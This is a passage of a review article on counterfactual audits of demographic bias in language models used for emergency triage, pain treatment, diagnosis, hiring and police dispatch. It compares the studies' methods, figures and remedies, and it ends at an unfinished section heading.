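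In an influential early study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Zack and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write teaching cases, diagnose patients, plan their care and assess them subjectively. They found racial and gender bias across the four tasks. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, GPT-4 wrote stereotyped cases and did not reflect the real demographic spread of medical conditions.

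Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, giving nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, in 32 demographic versions each, and collecting 1.7 million outputs. According to the summary in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the models' advice on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment differed by race, income, housing and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification. An experiment of this size can detect very small effects, so statistical significance alone is weak evidence that a difference matters to patients. The size and direction of the difference are more informative.

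### Sex bias in emergency triage

Young and Matthews tested for sex bias with 9,368 cases from the emergency records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each case included the patient's real age, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. The records contain no names, so the researchers added a first name typical of the patient's sex and race. For 9,346 cases, they wrote a second version with the opposite sex and a matching name. Five models assigned an ESI level to every version under four different prompts, at temperature 0, and returned 374,275 usable answers.

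The table shows the results for the ordinary prompt. The ratio compares flips that made the female version less urgent with flips that made the male version less urgent. The last column gives the net excess, calculated from the other two columns. For DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, 12 flips per 100 pairs split into about 8.2 against women and 3.8 against men, a net excess of 4.4.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio of flips against women to flips against men | Net excess against women, per 100 pairs |
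|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash had a directional bias against women. The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 were too close to 1 to distinguish from an even split. Nemotron-3-Super's ratio indicates a slight bias against men, but the model changed its answer so often that its net excess of changes against men was about as large as Gemini-3-Flash's against women.

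The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent than the man in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1. This resembles the error in the 54-year-old woman's case. However, Young and Matthews did not establish which rating in each pair was correct, so in some of the 91 pairs DeepSeek may have rated the man too urgent rather than the woman not urgent enough.

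Gemini's bias also grew with the patient's age. Its ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over. Research on how clinicians treat heart attacks has found the opposite pattern, with the gap in hospital deaths between women and men largest among patients under 50. An auditor who relied on that pattern and tested only younger women would have missed Gemini's bias.

Most of the flips in some models probably had little to do with sex. Under one of the four prompts, the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral, which should leave the two versions of each case identical. DeepSeek still gave them different levels in 11.9% of pairs, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. These rates are close to or above the same models' rates with the patient's sex included, so they seem to reflect a baseline rate at which each model changes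 its answer regardless of sex. Young and Matthews measured that baseline directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%, but they interpreted all five flip rates as sensitivity to gender. Instability does not explain DeepSeek's directional bias, because its flips went mostly against women until the researchers removed the identifying details, and then split evenly.

DeepSeek also looked fair when the researchers checked its calibration against patients' actual outcomes. At every urgency level it assigned, the share of women who were admitted to the hospital, were transferred or died was within 1.3 percentage points of the share of men.

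A model can pass this check and still underrate the urgency of women's cases because calibration averages over everyone at a level. Suppose 500 women belong at ESI 3, and 43% of them need a hospital bed. The model wrongly adds 40 women from ESI 2, of whom 58% need one. The two percentages match DeepSeek's results for women, but the counts are invented. The share at ESI 3 who need a bed rises only from 43% to 44%, so a hospital that checked only calibration would miss that the 40 women were misclassified.

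All five models also endangered both sexes by too rarely assigning ESI 1, the level for patients who need resuscitation. Nurses assigned it to 16.8% of the sampled cases. Gemini assigned it to 1.6%, and it put 78% of the nurses' ESI 1 cases at ESI 2.

### Hiding the patient's sex and other remedies

Removing the identifying details, often called blinding, also tested a remedy. It worked best for Gemini-3-Flash, whose flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about as low as its instability floor. To check whether blinding reduced accuracy, Young and Matthews compared each model's levels with the nurses' using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini's agreement barely fell, from 0.598 to 0.584.

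Agreement with nurses fell more for other models. DeepSeek's ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.00, but its agreement fell from 0.535 to 0.446, and Nemotron's agreement fell by half. Some of this loss may come from hiding age, which is relevant to urgency. When the researchers hid only the name and sex, DeepSeek's flips still went against women somewhat more often, at 1.25 to 1. They attribute the remaining imbalance to age, although this follow-up compared each stripped note with the original instead of comparing a female version with a male one.

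Blinding also hides the patient's sex when it matters, such as in a possible ectopic pregnancy. To avoid this, a hospital would have to decide whether sex matters before the model reads the note, which requires some of the judgment that triage is supposed to supply.

Telling the models to ignore demographics gave mixed results. The instruction reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without loss of accuracy, but it hardly affected DeepSeek's. Two models became less stable, with Mistral's flip rate rising from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%, though neither developed a bias against women.

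Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with the nurses. Gemini assigned ESI 1, the most urgent level, to 93% of cases, so its agreement dropped to almost zero. Young and Matthews suggest that the models treated each risk factor they listed as another reason for urgency.

With the reasoning prompt, DeepSeek's net excess against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 per 100 pairs, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. The ratio alone is misleading here because the flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. The gap between the shares of men and women who received ESI 1 or 2 also grew, from 2.4 percentage points to 7.5.

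These results apply to one generic reasoning prompt, given to models that do not reason at length by default. A prompt that followed the four ESI questions more closely might work better. Hospitals should test any such change on their own model before relying on it, since the same prompt helped one model and made another worse.

### A baseline from human triage records

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how biased its current triage is. Researchers cannot send a nurse the same real patient twice with only the sex changed, so Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions in the records of Bordeaux University Hospital in France. They switched the patient's sex in 72,444 records set aside for testing and compared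 the model's predictions for the two versions. If nurses had tended to give women less urgent levels for the same symptoms, the model should have learned to do the same.

The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent level (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). When the researchers repeated the procedure with MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database from which Young and Matthews drew their cases, the difference was 2.2 points (1.7 to 2.7).

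Young and Matthews describe the bias in their audit as substantially larger than this, but they compare a ratio of flips with a difference in percentage points. The net excess in the table above is on the same scale as the Bordeaux figures. By that measure, DeepSeek's bias against women was about twice that of the model trained on Boston records, Gemini's was slightly smaller, and the other three models showed little bias or leaned against men. The comparison is rough because Young and Matthews deliberately sampled every urgency level and type of complaint, whereas the imitation study used the hospital's ordinary mix of patients.

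Two further results suggest that the bias came from the recorded decisions. The French records include the triage nurse's sex, and the difference was larger when the nurse was a woman and close to zero when the nurse was a man. A meaningless quirk of the software would be unlikely to vary with the nurse's sex. With the Boston data, the researchers removed all signs of the patient's sex and retrained the model. The average gap between men and women disappeared and agreement with the recorded levels did not fall, whereas some ready-made models lost accuracy when a prompt hid the patient's sex.

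Guerra-Adames and colleagues stress that they measured a model of the records, not the nurses. Such a model can exaggerate a pattern or smooth it out, and nurses see things they don't write down. The average difference in Bordeaux was also tiny, about 0.01 of a triage level. If it applied to all emergency visits in France, women would receive roughly 110,000 additional less urgent ratings each year, but the researchers warn that this figure is an illustration, not a count of harmed patients.

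### Pain treatment

Pain treatment is a likely place to find bias because doctors have no objective test for pain. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Studies have repeatedly found that minority patients in the United States get less pain relief than White patients. When researchers built Q-Pain, a set of pain cases for testing language models, they found that two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, also treated patients differently by race and gender.

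The same two researchers who audited triage looked for this bias in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. The researchers gave most configurations 50 Q-Pain cases written by a clinician and six acute pain cases of their own. Each case had eight versions, covering four racial groups and both sexes, and the researchers compared the other seven with the White man's.

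In a pilot test, models given the patient's own pain score copied it in 61% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. The test could not detect bias because the models were not assessing the pain themselves. The researchers therefore replaced the score with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The pain ratings are strong evidence that any bias was small, because the data on the Q-Pain cases exclude any difference larger than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction applied separately within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

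The evidence on opioids is less conclusive. The margin of uncertainty was as wide as about 16 percentage points for comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, and the results for the six acute cases were even less precise. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered Q-Pain also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. Cases that call for an opioid this clearly leave little room for bias to appear. These data rule out a gap as large as the 11 points in the emergency patients for most comparisons, but they do not rule out a gap of a few points.

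The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White man, Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The Q-Pain clinician had chosen the lower dose in every case. A more precise copy of Gemma, run through an outside provider, recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often than the compressed copy on the researchers' own computer.

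### Labels and tone in a patient's notes

Audits that change only race or sex can miss other details that affect how a model treats a patient. Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 18 kinds of detail and compared the models' choices with what later happened to real patients. Alexander (2026) describes the design in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Using records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, the researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked several models to choose which of the two to treat first. They then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and asked again, for a total of 221,556 comparisons.

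Most counterfactual audits cannot show which of two answers is wrong. Here, the patient who later got worse is known, so if the added detail moves a model's choice away from that patient, the change is harmful.

With neutral summaries, the models performed well above chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the models switch away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and the effect was harmful in every model and dataset. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused the same switch in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording caused harmful changes more often than neutral wording for the same idea, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status produced no consistent harmful shift.

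Frequent visits and psychiatric illness can be relevant to a diagnosis, so a model should not always ignore them. But these patients were the ones at greater risk, and the label made some models less likely to identify them as such. The results varied widely between models. They come from two US academic hospitals and from choices between two patients, which are simpler than ranking a full waiting room.

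*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the tone of the notes more closely. Clinicians sometimes write in ways that cast doubt on patients, blame them or disparage them. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in one of the study's neutral notes is "insisting" that he has it in the stigmatising version. The researchers wrote cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, and added up to 21 stigmatising phrases to each. Nine models then chose among four treatments. In the sickle cell case, the options ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a high dose of a strong opioid.

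All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single phrase was enough to change some decisions, and more phrases had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt affected treatment most. The patient's name, age, gender and race, which the study also varied, had far less influence than the tone of the notes.

Some of the altered phrases changed the facts as well as the tone. One neutral note said a patient had 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needed opioids for them. The stigmatising version called the patient "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. It left out the number of crises and suggested an addiction, so a model might reasonably respond to the different information. The pairs about a patient who "insists" have less of this problem, which makes them better evidence of bias. The scoring also treats more intensive care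 as better, which is not always true of opioids.

Stigmatising language can bias a model's output even if the model does not use race. Sickle cell disease in the United States mainly affects Black people, and all the sickle cell patients in the study were Black. If clinicians write about these patients with more suspicion, a model influenced by that wording will recommend less pain relief for them. Hiding the patients' race would not help, because the suspicion is in sentences that the model needs to read.

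Huang and colleagues tried remedies that helped only partly. They took the most affected model for each condition and let it reason for longer, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model rewrite the notes in neutral language before it made a decision worked less well, possibly because the models failed to recognise many of the phrases that influenced them.

### Social details in children's triage

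A hospital may prefer an open model because it can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* tested such models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. It added one line of context to each case, such as the family's insurance, language or housing, and compared the new ESI level with the model's original answer. The prompt told the models to disregard this kind of information.

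The models often changed the level when details were added. Across all the added details, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B changed it in 16% of tests, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is many times larger, changed it in 41%. Medical training did not reliably help either, as one version of Google's medical model MedGemma also changed the level in 41% of tests.

These rates overstate bias, since they compare a note with an extra line to one without. Adding "English" as the family's language changed Qwen's answer in 19% of cases, which suggests that almost any extra line could change its answer. A better test compares two versions of the same line. When the line placed the child in a high-income neighbourhood, Qwen lowered the urgency in 14.5% of cases, compared with 3.1% for a low-income area. Qwen also raised the urgency more often for families who needed an interpreter than for those who spoke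 English. In both comparisons, the model was more cautious with the disadvantaged child, which could protect these children but also make others wait longer.

Further training reduced the problem. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen on about 117,000 cases with urgency levels assigned by nurses, along with a smaller set of expert examples. Its answers changed in 5.3% of tests, a third of the original rate. To check that it had not simply learned to ignore added text, they also inserted facts that should matter. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 86% for the original. However, training on nurses' decisions can also pass on the nurses' biases, and this test could not detect a bias already present in the answer without the extra line.

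### Clear and ambiguous cases

Demographic cues may have more influence when the medical facts leave the answer open. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* by writing 1,152 cases that varied the patient's gender, race, age, wealth, English proficiency and place of residence. Half described unmistakable anorexia nervosa. The other half had vaguer symptoms that could also suggest depression or another disorder. Ten configurations from five model families each named the most likely diagnosis.

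In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the diagnosis depended heavily on race:

| Patient | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | Less often than White patients |

McCalla and colleagues write that Latine patients were over nine times more likely than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. That number is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. The percentages in the table show that Latine patients received the diagnosis about 2.9 times as often, which is still a very large effect. All ten configurations also diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

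The pattern only partly matches stereotypes. Clinicians have long pictured anorexia as a disease of affluent White girls, and the models did diagnose it more often in wealthier patients. But they diagnosed it less often in women than in men, and most often in Asian patients. In 720 attempts across ten configurations, they never diagnosed depression in a White woman, which is surprising enough that other researchers should try to reproduce it.

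The experiment probably shows more bias than would appear in a clinic. The prompt allowed one diagnosis and no explanation, so a model could not say that the case was uncertain or ask another question, as a careful clinician would. Several of the models were also old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Still, the same models answered the clear and ambiguous cases under the same rules, and the comparison shows that an audit using only textbook cases would have found no bias in them.

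### Why some audits find bias and others do not

The difference between clear and ambiguous cases helps explain why the pain and triage audits reached such different results. In the pain study, the medical facts accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the models' pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, which left little for the patient's identity to influence. Triage of chest pain requires more interpretation. Sweating and tightness can suggest either a heart problem or anxiety, and a model's assumptions about men and women can affect which one it chooses. None of the six acute cases in the pain study involved chest pain, the complaint for which DeepSeek and Gemini were most biased.

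The two studies also differed in how small an effect they could detect. DeepSeek's net excess against women in triage was 4.4 per 100 pairs, which Young and Matthews could detect because they had more than 9,000 pairs. The pain study had 50 main cases and could not rule out differences of that size in opioid decisions. A bias as large as DeepSeek's could therefore exist in both tasks but be detected only in the triage study. For pain ratings, where the margins are narrow, the apparent lack of bias is more likely to be real.

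The two studies had no models in common, so differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement. Developers have trained newer systems to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex. This could explain why the few differences in pain treatment favoured Black patients, although the researchers did not test this. Such training might not cover a phrase like "insists that the pain is severe". In the study by Huang and colleagues, the same models' answers were fairly stable when the patient's race changed, but much less so when the tone of the notes changed.

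A null result on pain therefore gives a hospital little reassurance about chest pain, and a bias in DeepSeek-V3.1 is little evidence about the model the hospital plans to buy. The hospital needs to test that model on the decisions it will be used for, with enough borderline cases to detect the smallest gap that would matter to its patients.

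## Experiments in hiring, lending and police dispatch

Economists tested employers with matched applications long before anyone tested language models this way. In a correspondence study, researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications of equal quality under different names, then count the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent almost 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names.

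In a counterfactual audit of hiring, a language model takes the employer's place and rates the same résumé under two names. Economists have to compare averages across many employers, because a single employer who received both versions would notice. A model that starts afresh with each prompt has no record of the first résumé, so an auditor can compare its two answers directly. But the model's rating of an invented applicant affects nobody, whereas a callback in 2004 was an employer's actual decision about whom to interview.

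### Conflicting results from early models

*Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023), an early audit, asked ChatGPT to rate applicants who differed only in names that signalled their ethnicity and sex. Both affected the ratings, and sex mattered mainly when applicants sought jobs that few people of their sex do. Later audits gave conflicting results on who benefits.

Two experiments found that models favoured women and minorities. Tamkin and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans. The model tended to favour women and non-White people but disadvantaged older people. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) changed the names and pronouns in job applications to a school district and had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate them. According to Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, women and minorities received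 ratings a few percentage points higher than White men. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or described the district as mostly White.

Other audits found penalties for some groups. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reproduced some stereotypes when it scored résumés under 32 names. When it wrote résumés, it gave women less experience and gave Asian and Hispanic applicants signs of being immigrants, such as a foreign education. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) tested an OpenAI model on about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. The model scored women higher than equally qualified men but Black men lower than White men.

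Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the strongest bias, with models favouring Black-sounding names in fewer than 10% of tests. *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, from Science News Explores, reports that Black men fared worst. Like a search engine, the models converted each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by how closely they matched the job. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive answers, but that training may not affect such rankings, so an employer can't assume that a chat model's good result applies to a search tool.

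### Newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) offers a better comparison because it gave 13 older and newer models the same test. Each model answered yes or no to matched male and female applicants. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Gap in yes answers, men minus women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 (not significant) |
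| Gemma-4-31B | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 13 models, was the only one that significantly favoured men and the only one that favoured White applicants. Ten of the other twelve favoured women.

These gaps are small but clearly directional. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827. Together with the 1.92-point gap, these counts imply about 48,000 pairs. The two answers differed in 5.4% of them, and those differences favoured men about two to one.

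The direction of bias therefore seems to have reversed after GPT-3.5, but one older model is weak evidence of a general trend. The OpenAI model that scored women higher in the test of 361,000 résumés dates from early 2024 or before, so the design of the test matters as well as the model's age. Tambe, one of Gaebler's co-authors, and his colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models not to discriminate. That would be consistent with the reversal, but neither experiment tested the cause. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash came close to equal treatment on this test.

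Some newer models still favour men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) showed several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. Most of the models tended to choose the man, especially for better-paid jobs. Women received between 1.4% and 87.3% of callbacks, depending on the model. These figures are so extreme partly because the candidates' qualifications did not differ, which meant that even a slight preference for one sex could decide almost every answer.

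### Choices between two people

Many real decisions require choosing between people, as when a manager has one promotion to give. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of résumés and found that they chose the one with a woman's name more often. When the models rated résumés one at a time, they gave those with women's and men's names nearly equal scores.

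*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extended the test to 24 kinds of decision and 20 models. Half of the decisions were about who should receive a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and the rest were about who should bear a loss, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each model compared two different documents, one labelled as a man's and one as a woman's, and then compared them again with the labels swapped.

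| Type of decision | Women chosen | Men chosen | Effect size (Cohen's *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, sex stated | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Favourable, sex field removed | 54.1% | 45.9% | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable, sex stated | 48.7% | 51.3% | −0.05 |

If the labels had no effect, each sex would win half the time. Women won 56.4% of the time, which means that the woman won under both labelings in about 13 more document pairs per 100 than the man did. Cohen's *h* measures the distance between two proportions, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Rozado's figure of 0.26 compares women's share with men's, which counts any gain twice because a rise in one share lowers the other equally. Comparing women's share with an even split gives 0.13.

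Women had a statistically significant advantage in ten of the twelve favourable decisions, including promotions and mortgages. The exceptions were triage and organ allocation, both medical decisions. Among the unfavourable decisions, which included layoffs and evictions, the only significant difference was that the models blamed men more often for relationship conflicts. If the models simply rated women as better employees, they should have laid off more men. The preference therefore seems to depend on whether the decision grants a benefit, and an audit of layoffs alone would have missed it.

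Ethnicity had much less effect. The models chose White candidates slightly less often in favourable decisions, and the difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field. Removing the field for sex eliminated only about a third of women's advantage, probably because first names still revealed the candidate's sex. Rozado recommends masking such details but didn't remove the names in the experiment, so it doesn't show how well full masking would work. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as being a woman did.

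The Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, published the report. Its main finding matches the Wharton results and those for most of the models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, so the publisher's politics are a weak reason to doubt the numbers. Rozado suggests that models may absorb ideas about corrective justice from elite media and universities, but this explanation deserves more caution because none of the experiments tested where the preference came from.

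### How an average can hide opposite biases

In November 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study that tested models at two stages of hiring. Six models first wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's sex assigned at random. Models then screened the résumés and suggested salaries. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

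Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the gap between women's and men's screening scores was close to zero when averaged over all occupations, but that women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. Opposite gaps like these can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model shortlists 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men who apply to be electricians, and 50 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men who apply to be nurses. The model then shortlists 95 of 200 applications from each sex, although it treated the sexes unequally in both jobs.

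This may explain some of the disagreement between earlier audits, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a management researcher who commented on the study for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). An audit that used mostly engineering jobs would find bias against women, and one that used mostly care jobs would find bias against men. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern when they had a model score more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs. Relabelling women's CVs as men's raised their scores for truck-driving jobs, and relabelling men's CVs as women's raised their scores for nursing and primary-school teaching jobs.

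The gaps in the PNAS study were small, at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations, but they can decide whether applicants near an employer's cut-off pass. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female applicant was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. This gap matters more when fewer applicants pass. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, which is 90% of the men's rate. If only 15% of men pass, 10.2% of women do, which is 68% of the men's rate. Only the second case would be flagged under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a selection process when one group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

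The average gap in recommended salary was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Carrasco Farré notes that this is far smaller than the real pay gap between men and women. The 1.6% gap could still persist if an employer used the recommended salary as an opening offer and calculated later raises as a percentage of it.

Two remedies did not work well. The researchers removed direct references to sex from the résumés, but a program could still identify the assigned sex from the remaining text 81% of the time, compared with about half the time by guessing. Hiding applicants' names may therefore leave many clues in the wording, particularly if a model wrote the résumé. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. Giving the writing model more detail about education and experience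 reduced the differences in what it wrote, but some differences in screening remained.

### Police dispatch

The effect of missing detail is clearest in an experiment on emergency calls. Some US call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, and researchers have proposed using it for police emergencies too. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested how 11 models ranked police emergency calls on a scale based on the Police Priority Dispatch System. The scale runs from OMEGA, which needs no officer, through ALPHA, BRAVO and DELTA to ECHO, which needs specialists at once. DELTA is for violence that is happening or has just happened.

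The researchers wrote 15 calls in two versions each. For religion, one version added a Muslim name or Islamic dress such as a hijab. For race, one version described the suspect as a Black man. For sex, the versions swapped a man and a woman. The researchers ran every version through each model 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, giving 19,800 answers in total. The openings and endings of the calls varied between runs but matched within each pair, so that they would not favour either version.

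Six of the calls described violence in progress, and the rest described ambiguous situations, such as someone loitering or leaving a bag behind. The average absolute difference between the two versions was 0.015 levels for the violent calls and 0.207 levels, about 14 times as much, for the ambiguous ones. The difference was at least half a level for 34 combinations of model, call and language, all involving ambiguous calls.

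The direction also depended on the situation. In the table, +1 would mean the added or changed detail made the call one level more urgent.

| Call | Detail | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim name or dress | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| A man with a backpack waits near a monument | Muslim name or dress | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Someone follows the caller home | Female victim instead of male | +0.27 | +0.37 |
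| Someone follows the caller home | Suspect described as a Black man | −0.22 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| A drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect described as a Black man | +0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| One person hits another in the street | Woman instead of man | 0 | 0 |

The first row fits a simple stereotype of Muslims as dangerous, but the second does not. A few models produced most of the effect at the monument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the monument call 1.7 levels lower in English and 2 levels lower in Mandarin when the man appeared to be Muslim. Developers may have trained some models to avoid treating Muslims as suspects, but the experiment could not test this.

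Raising a call's priority can send armed officers to a man who has merely forgotten his bag, and lowering it can leave a caller waiting while someone follows them home. Like Young and Matthews, Guey and colleagues did not establish which version of each case got the right level. Models could also give both versions the same wrong level. The researchers had written one hostage call as an example of ECHO, but the models consistently rated it DELTA in both versions.

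The race calls compared "a Black man" with a man whose race the caller didn't mention. No version described a White man, so part of the difference may come from having any description at all. Random variation could also have inflated the average for ambiguous calls, because that average ignores direction and counts every chance difference as positive. If a model were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring levels, 30 independent runs of each version would produce an average difference of about 0.10 by chance. Chance probably contributed less than that, since the researchers used temperature 0 and matched the openings. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence. For the abandoned backpack, nine of the 11 models gave the apparently Muslim man a higher priority in English.

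### Why ambiguous cases matter for safety tests

The same bias can change the decision in one case and not in another. Suppose a model gives each call an internal danger score from 0 to 100 and sends officers immediately at 60 or above, and that mentioning a certain group always adds 4 points. A stabbing that scores 95 without the mention scores 99 with it, and officers leave immediately either way. An abandoned bag that scores 58 rises to 62, and the decision changes. An auditor who sees only the decisions will detect the bias only in calls that score at least 56 but below 60 without the mention.

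Real models may not work this way. Another possibility is that they rely more on group membership when they have little other information. Economists call this statistical discrimination when human employers do it. An employer may judge an applicant by the average of a group when the application contains little about the individual. Either mechanism would explain why the dispatch models differed most on vague calls, and why race changed the diagnosis in ambiguous cases of eating disorder but hardly ever in clear ones.

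The result of a safety test can therefore depend largely on which cases it includes. Developers often want to know whether a model will fail in an emergency, so they test it on severe, unmistakable ones. If 90% of the calls in such a test were like the violent calls in the dispatch audit and 10% were like the ambiguous ones, the average difference would be 0.034 of a level, about a sixth of the difference on ambiguous calls alone. A dispatch centre could approve the model based on that figure and then use it mostly for ambiguous calls, where it is least fair.

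Dispatchers also most need help with these calls. An analysis of 515,155 police calls, which Guey and colleagues cite, found that dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress calls correctly but only 83% of the others. A centre should therefore test plenty of borderline calls and report those results separately. It should also test clear emergencies, because a model that underrates a stabbing is dangerous regardless of who the suspect is.

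Results also depend on the language of the test, so a city that tests its system only in English learns little about the results for callers who speak other languages. The average difference over all calls was similar in English (0.133 of a level) and Mandarin (0.128), but the effect of sex was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079) and the effect of race was about twice as large in English (0.109 against 0.055).

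### Weighting bias by the harm it can cause

A benchmark that covers many uses raises another problem of averaging. HALF, the benchmark by Mekky and colleagues, combines a model's fairness scores using weights of 3 for severe uses, 2 for moderate ones and 1 for mild ones:

HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) ÷ sum of weights

Eight models answered 12 sets of test questions. The recruitment test matched anonymised CVs with job descriptions, changed only the applicant's identity and compared acceptance rates. Fairness scores on this test ranged from 0.13 for the smallest Llama model to 0.71 for Claude 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

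Mekky and colleagues report that weighting by harm substantially changed the ranking of the models, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth, but their own scores do not support this. They give GPT-4.1 an unweighted score of 60.3, but the plain average of its 12 scores is 48.6, close to its weighted score of 47.5. With plain averages, GPT-4.1 is fifth both before and after weighting, and weighting only swaps two pairs of neighbouring models. The weights have little effect because half of the tests are already in the severe group, so weighting raises that group's share of the total only from one half to two thirds.

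A weighted average can also let a good result in one use make up for a dangerous result in another. Claude 4 had the highest HALF score, 60.7, but scored only 0.28 on legal judgments. An employer should look at the recruitment result for the model it plans to use, and a court should look at the legal result. Harm weights are more useful for deciding which uses to test most thoroughly than for averaging scores.

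### What simulated decisions leave out

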